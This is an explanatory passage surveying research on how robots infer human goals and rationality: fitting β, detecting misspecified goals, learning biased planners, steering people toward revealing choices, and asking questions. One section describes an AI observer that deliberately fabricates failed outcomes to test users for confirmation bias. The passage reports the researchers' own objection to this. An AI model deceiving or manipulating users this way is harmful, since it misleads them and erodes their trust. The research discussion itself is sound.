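The robot also needs a way to arrive at the 12 per cent, which in the Boltzmann model depends on β. Designers often just set β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead gave people a goal that the robot already knew and chose the β that made their behaviour most probable. For example, if someone is told to treat cooking as worth 3 and biscuits as worth 2, and cooks on 73 evenings out of 100, the estimate of β is ln(73/27) / (3 − 2), or about 1.

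In simulations on a coloured grid, the robot estimated β from five responses for each of four known goals, and was off by only about 0.05 on average. When the simulated people were very noisy, it had far less regret than a robot that assumed β was 1, and did about as well as a robot that knew the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by Δ, a robot that assumes a rationality of β̂ gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂Δ) under the true goal. When Δ is 1, this limit is 0.37 for β̂ = 1 and 0.007 for β̂ = 5. A robot that expects nearly perfect choices can therefore rule out the true goal because of one mistake.

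Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that underestimating β is harmless if the person is optimal, because the true goal still explains the behaviour as well as any other. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the earlier example of three reward gaps contradicts it. A robot that assumes a β of 1 and only ever sees the better choice will come to favour a gap of 3, even if the true gap is 1. In the simulations, too, underestimating β increased the error in the inferred rewards, but it hardly affected regret, since rewards of the wrong size can still lead to the right behaviour. The advice to guess low is sound when the robot only has to rank options, but less sound when it has to weigh them against risks.

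Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors weren't random. One discounted the future too heavily and cared mostly about the best moment. On a scale where acting at random scores 1, the robot's regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when it knew the person's actual biases.

The kitchen example suggests how fitting β works and when it fails. If dinner is known to be worth 3 and biscuits 2, the short-sighted person eats the biscuits every time. The best-fitting β is then 0, so the robot ignores their behaviour and at least isn't misled. But if cooking is worth only 0.75, the same person looks perfectly rational, and the robot trusts them completely. With simulated optimists, Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β also varied from one goal to another, and that fitting it gave no improvement over the default.

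A good fit isn't enough to identify a person's goal either. For people who discounted the future extremely heavily, nearly all the candidate goals reproduced the behaviour almost exactly and equally well.

### When comparisons reveal more than demonstrations

The value of β also affects which kind of evidence the robot should collect. A person giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could do, so the choice can reveal a lot. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal the most about fairly rational people, but that comparisons between two options reveal more about very noisy ones.

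Suppose a person wants soup that is either spicy or mild and either thick or thin, with all four combinations equally likely. Alone in the kitchen, they can choose from 16 actions. Four of these produce the four soups, and a soup scores 1 for each feature that matches what the person wants and −1 for each that doesn't. The other 12 actions score 0 whatever the person wants.

| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from the best comparison |
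|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 3 | 1.89 bits | 0.98 bits |

At low β, the person spends most of their time on the 12 uninformative actions, which a comparison removes. At high β, they go straight to the soup they want, which reveals the answers to both questions at once, while a comparison gives at most one bit.

A robot with the wrong β can therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and misread the feedback it gets. In one set of simulations, where comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, knowing β helped mainly by letting the robot choose better questions. When demonstrations were the most reliable and the default β was too high for every type of feedback, knowing β helped mainly by letting the robot interpret the answers better.

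Seven people then tried the grid task, with slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study was very small and depended on people pursuing goals they had been given. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to give someone a calibration goal outside the laboratory.

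### When no goal explains the behaviour

Sometimes the best estimate of β is low because the person's goal is not one the robot has considered. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that checks for this. It keeps a joint belief about the goal and β, and flags a possible missing goal if the most probable β is below a threshold under every goal it knows.

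(They also fix the overall size of the reward weights, because choices alone can't separate it from β.)

A robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table illustrates the method. Its model includes goals a person might care about, which are moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right goal with the highest available β. After a real person's rougher demonstration, it inferred the same goal with a lower β. It then saw a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a goal its model didn't include. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the goals in its model, at the lowest values of β.

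A robot can't tell from a low β alone whether a person has a strange goal or is careless. The robot in the curry example assumes that people's enjoyment can only rise or fall with spiciness. If it scores mild, medium and hot as −1, 0 and 1, or the reverse, then under either goal the probability of ordering medium is 1 / (1 + e^β + e^−β), which is greatest when β is 0. Ten orders of medium are therefore about 22 times as likely if β is 0 as if β is 1, and the robot concludes that the customer is choosing at random. But a random customer would order medium ten times running only once in 59,049 tries. A low β suggests noise when the choices are scattered, but choices this regular suggest that the model is missing something.

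The robot's model of the person may be missing a bias instead of a goal. The warning also gets weaker as the robot considers more goals, as in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, because the robot will find a goal that nearly fits and attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. Bobu and colleagues think the only remedy is to get much more, and more varied, input from the person, until no single goal can explain all of it.

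### Learning the planner

If a person's errors follow a pattern that no value of β describes, the robot could try to learn the pattern. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A robot that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might decide that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

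Shah and colleagues represent the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation in the Bellman equation. In the first version of their method, the robot starts with tasks where it knows the person's rewards, and adjusts the network until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. It then keeps the network fixed and, in each new task, adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces what the person does.

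The second version doesn't need any known rewards. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then the robot adjusts both the network and the rewards to fit the person's behavior. This assumes the person is close to optimal. Both versions also assume people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

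The method was tested on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, avoided it, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged their chances of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows the reward the robot earned using the goals it inferred, as a share of the maximum.

| How the robot models the person | Average share of maximum reward |
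|---|---|
| Assumes they are optimal | 67% |
| Assumes they are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 85–86% |
| Learns planner and rewards from scratch | −4 to 3% |

A share can be negative because some squares had penalties. The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Without known rewards or a starting assumption, the robot did about as badly as if it had learned nothing.

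Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the network was a poor planner. With an optimal person, the robot earned only about 87 per cent of the maximum using the learned network, compared with 98.1 per cent using an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their own figures support learning somewhat more than that. The exact calculation also earned 96 or 97 per cent with noiseless people who faced temptation, but it averaged only 72 per cent over all the simulated people, so it must have done much worse with some of the others. The learned planner looks like the better choice for a robot that doesn't know whom it will meet. We can't infer much about real people from either figure, though, because the robot had 8,000 examples of complete policies, 7,000 of them with known rewards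 in the first version, and no household could provide anything like that.

### Steering people to revealing choices

So far the robot has taken whatever behaviour it was given. It could instead try to bring about situations where different explanations predict different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, do this for goals. They score each state s by how much the candidate goals disagree about the person's next action:

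M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s)), with the sum running over all pairs of goals

Here πᵢ(s) gives the probability of each action for a person with goal i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. A state with a score above some threshold is a *critical decision point*. The robot looks a few moves ahead and picks the action that best combines progress on the task with information about the goal.

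A person and a robot take turns acting in a kitchen to make either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ingredients, so the person soon has little left to do except put the kale in the bowl or the pan. The robot learns from that action which dish they are making.

In simulations with 30 recipes, this robot usually identified the dish for good about halfway through. The robot and the simulated person took an average of 0.7 unnecessary steps in recipes that needed an average of 18.7 steps. With the other methods tested, they took between 7 and 11 unnecessary steps. In one of those methods, the robot always sought the most information about the goal, which led it to fetch ingredients the person didn't want.

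The same idea worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker drove the hider towards places where their next move would reveal their route. A physical robot using this method caught the hider in about 27 time steps. It took 24 steps longer when it only chased the hider and 39 steps longer when it explored at random. One of the researchers played the human in the physical trials of both tasks, so the trials show that the system runs on real hardware but not how ordinary people would respond.

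Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goal, so their method distinguishes between goals and would need changes to distinguish teaching from habit. A robot could apply the same score to explanations instead of goals. Using the garden figures, and taking D as the difference in the probability of a detour, the disagreement between teaching and habit is 0 when the owner knows the robot is watching and 0.68 when the owner doesn't.

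But the basic score counts every pair of explanations equally, whatever the robot already believes. The watched walk separates the wandering mind from the other two explanations, and the unwatched walk separates habit from the other two, so both walks score 1.36. After two detours, the robot has nearly ruled out the wandering mind, and only the unwatched walk is of much use. The robot needs to weight each disagreement between explanations by how plausible those explanations still are.

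### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues interfere with the results of people's choices. To detect confirmation bias, the observer makes a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person notices and switches to another option, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

Suppose an investor believes that an adviser is right five times out of six, as if they had started from an even guess and then seen four good tips. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased investor would lower that estimate to 5/22, or 23 per cent, and other advisers with estimates of 33 and 38 per cent would look better. A biased investor who took every failure for a success would raise the estimate to 21/22, or 95 per cent, and stay with the adviser.

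In simulations, the observer could classify users with 95 per cent accuracy after about 16 rounds if it also dictated which option they chose. If it let them choose freely and only made the suspect option fail when they picked it, it needed 27 rounds. But this second test forced fewer failures on the average unbiased user, 9.6 instead of 16.1. Both tests needed far fewer than the 260 rounds that are guaranteed in theory to be enough for the first.

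These figures come from an extreme form of the bias. At the start of the main test, a biased user recognised only about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users initially recognised about one failure in nine, the gentler test didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, although the stricter one needed only 24. Real confirmation bias is presumably weaker still.

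Forced failures can also be useless for detecting a fixed bias, one that doesn't depend on what the person already believes. Someone who always recognises failures but sometimes mistakes a success for a failure sees forced failures just as an unbiased person does, so the robot still can't tell the two people apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose other fixed biases.

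Biechy and colleagues also argue against using the current test on people. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate users and could make them lose trust in the system or abandon it. A user who leaves may be annoyed or tired rather than unbiased, and one who stays may have good reasons for their belief. Identifying a bias also does not correct it. They say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that any trial needs consent, low stakes and evidence that users can check for themselves. For systems with many users, they suggest that observation might be enough to classify most people, and only the few ambiguous cases would need testing.

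In practice, the observer would probably be an AI system. The language model Qwen3-4B, which could only guess when it was shown choices alone, did better when it was also shown which results the observer had forced. After up to 256 rounds, its yes-or-no verdicts were right 68 per cent of the time in the stricter test and 55 per cent in the gentler one. Its confidence scores were more useful. Given one biased and one unbiased user, it scored the biased one higher up to 92 per cent of the time in the stricter test and 77 per cent in the gentler one. The scores therefore reflected much of the evidence, but the model's cutoff between yes and no was in the wrong place. Qwen3-4B is very small by current standards, and larger models might do better.

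Qwen3-4B also showed a bias similar to the one it was used to detect. When the researchers had it play a user who was confident in an option, it reported up to 35 per cent of that option's failures as successes.

### Asking the person

It may be easier to ask the owner about the greenhouse, since a question can provide information that no demonstration will. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β for how much attention the person paid to it. If someone carries a cup over a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may not have been thinking about it. The robot can't distinguish a reward weight near zero from a β near zero using demonstrations alone, so it puts the preferences it has inferred into words for the person to correct.

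In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot also asks about what the person's teaching left unclear. It first works out which features the teaching covered reliably. It then chooses pairs of movements that it expects will reveal the most about the remaining features, and asks the person to compare each pair.

Comparisons have another advantage when the person plans badly. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges how the world will respond can still judge two complete results, because nothing is left to predict. In the kitchen, a robot could put a cooked dinner and a packet of biscuits on the table and ask which the person would rather have. Even someone who never thinks more than ten minutes ahead can answer correctly. But a person who discounts the future may still ignore the endings when comparing two long sequences of events. In the simulations, some short-sighted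 people's comparisons revealed little about their goal even to a robot that knew their exact bias.

People can also explain themselves as they act. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses recordings of people thinking aloud as they work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol classified stretches of play as pursuing a goal, gathering information, or both, based on the players' words and what was happening in the game. One author checked 30 of these classifications and agreed with them all, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The researchers also sorted mistakes into false beliefs about the game, failed plans and slips in execution. They could check what was true in the game against its source code, whereas a household robot would have to judge whether its owner's beliefs were correct without such a reference.

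Asking questions takes time, and people leave out details when they speak. As Ghose and colleagues note, a person who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want it made with milk or water, and asking about every such detail would soon be tiresome. Answers can also be wrong. An owner who has walked past the greenhouse for years may invent a reason when asked, so the robot should treat the answer as strong evidence, not proof.

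### Acting while still unsure

The robot often has to act before it has settled on an explanation for the detours. Suppose it can water the greenhouse plants. Watering gains 10 points if the detours were a request to look after the plants, but loses 30 points if the plants are cacti that the owner waters themselves. The robot should water only if the probability of a request is above 30 / (10 + 30), or 0.75.

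The first calculation included only two explanations, teaching and a wandering mind, and after one detour the probability of teaching was 0.63. A robot that acted on the most likely explanation would water the plants and lose 5 on average. With habit included as a third explanation, the probability of teaching after two detours is 0.48, and watering would lose about 10.7 on average.

Asking would be better. If the time and annoyance of a question reduce the payoff by 1 and the answer is always right, asking is worth 0.48 × 10 − 1, or about 3.8. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, asking is still worth about 1.8. If it is wrong one time in four, even a "yes" raises the probability only to 0.74, which is slightly too low to justify watering, so the robot shouldn't ask.

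The robot may not need to know the explanation before taking a less risky action. If it only checks the greenhouse and reports any wilting, this might be worth 10 if the owner wants it and −1 otherwise, because of the battery power used. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a request is above 1/11. The robot gave teaching a probability of 0.2 before it had seen any detours, so it could have started checking on the first day.

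These calculations assume that the right explanation is on the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues suggest three responses when nothing on the list fits. A robot working alongside someone can stop and ask what they mean. A robot doing a task by itself can dismiss a correction it doesn't understand and carry on. The third option is to minimise the expected cost under the robot's current beliefs, which amounts to ignoring the input when every goal explains it equally badly. Ignoring a person is safe only if the robot's original plan was harmless. If someone pushes the arm away from their face and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it will find the push hard to explain and should stop.
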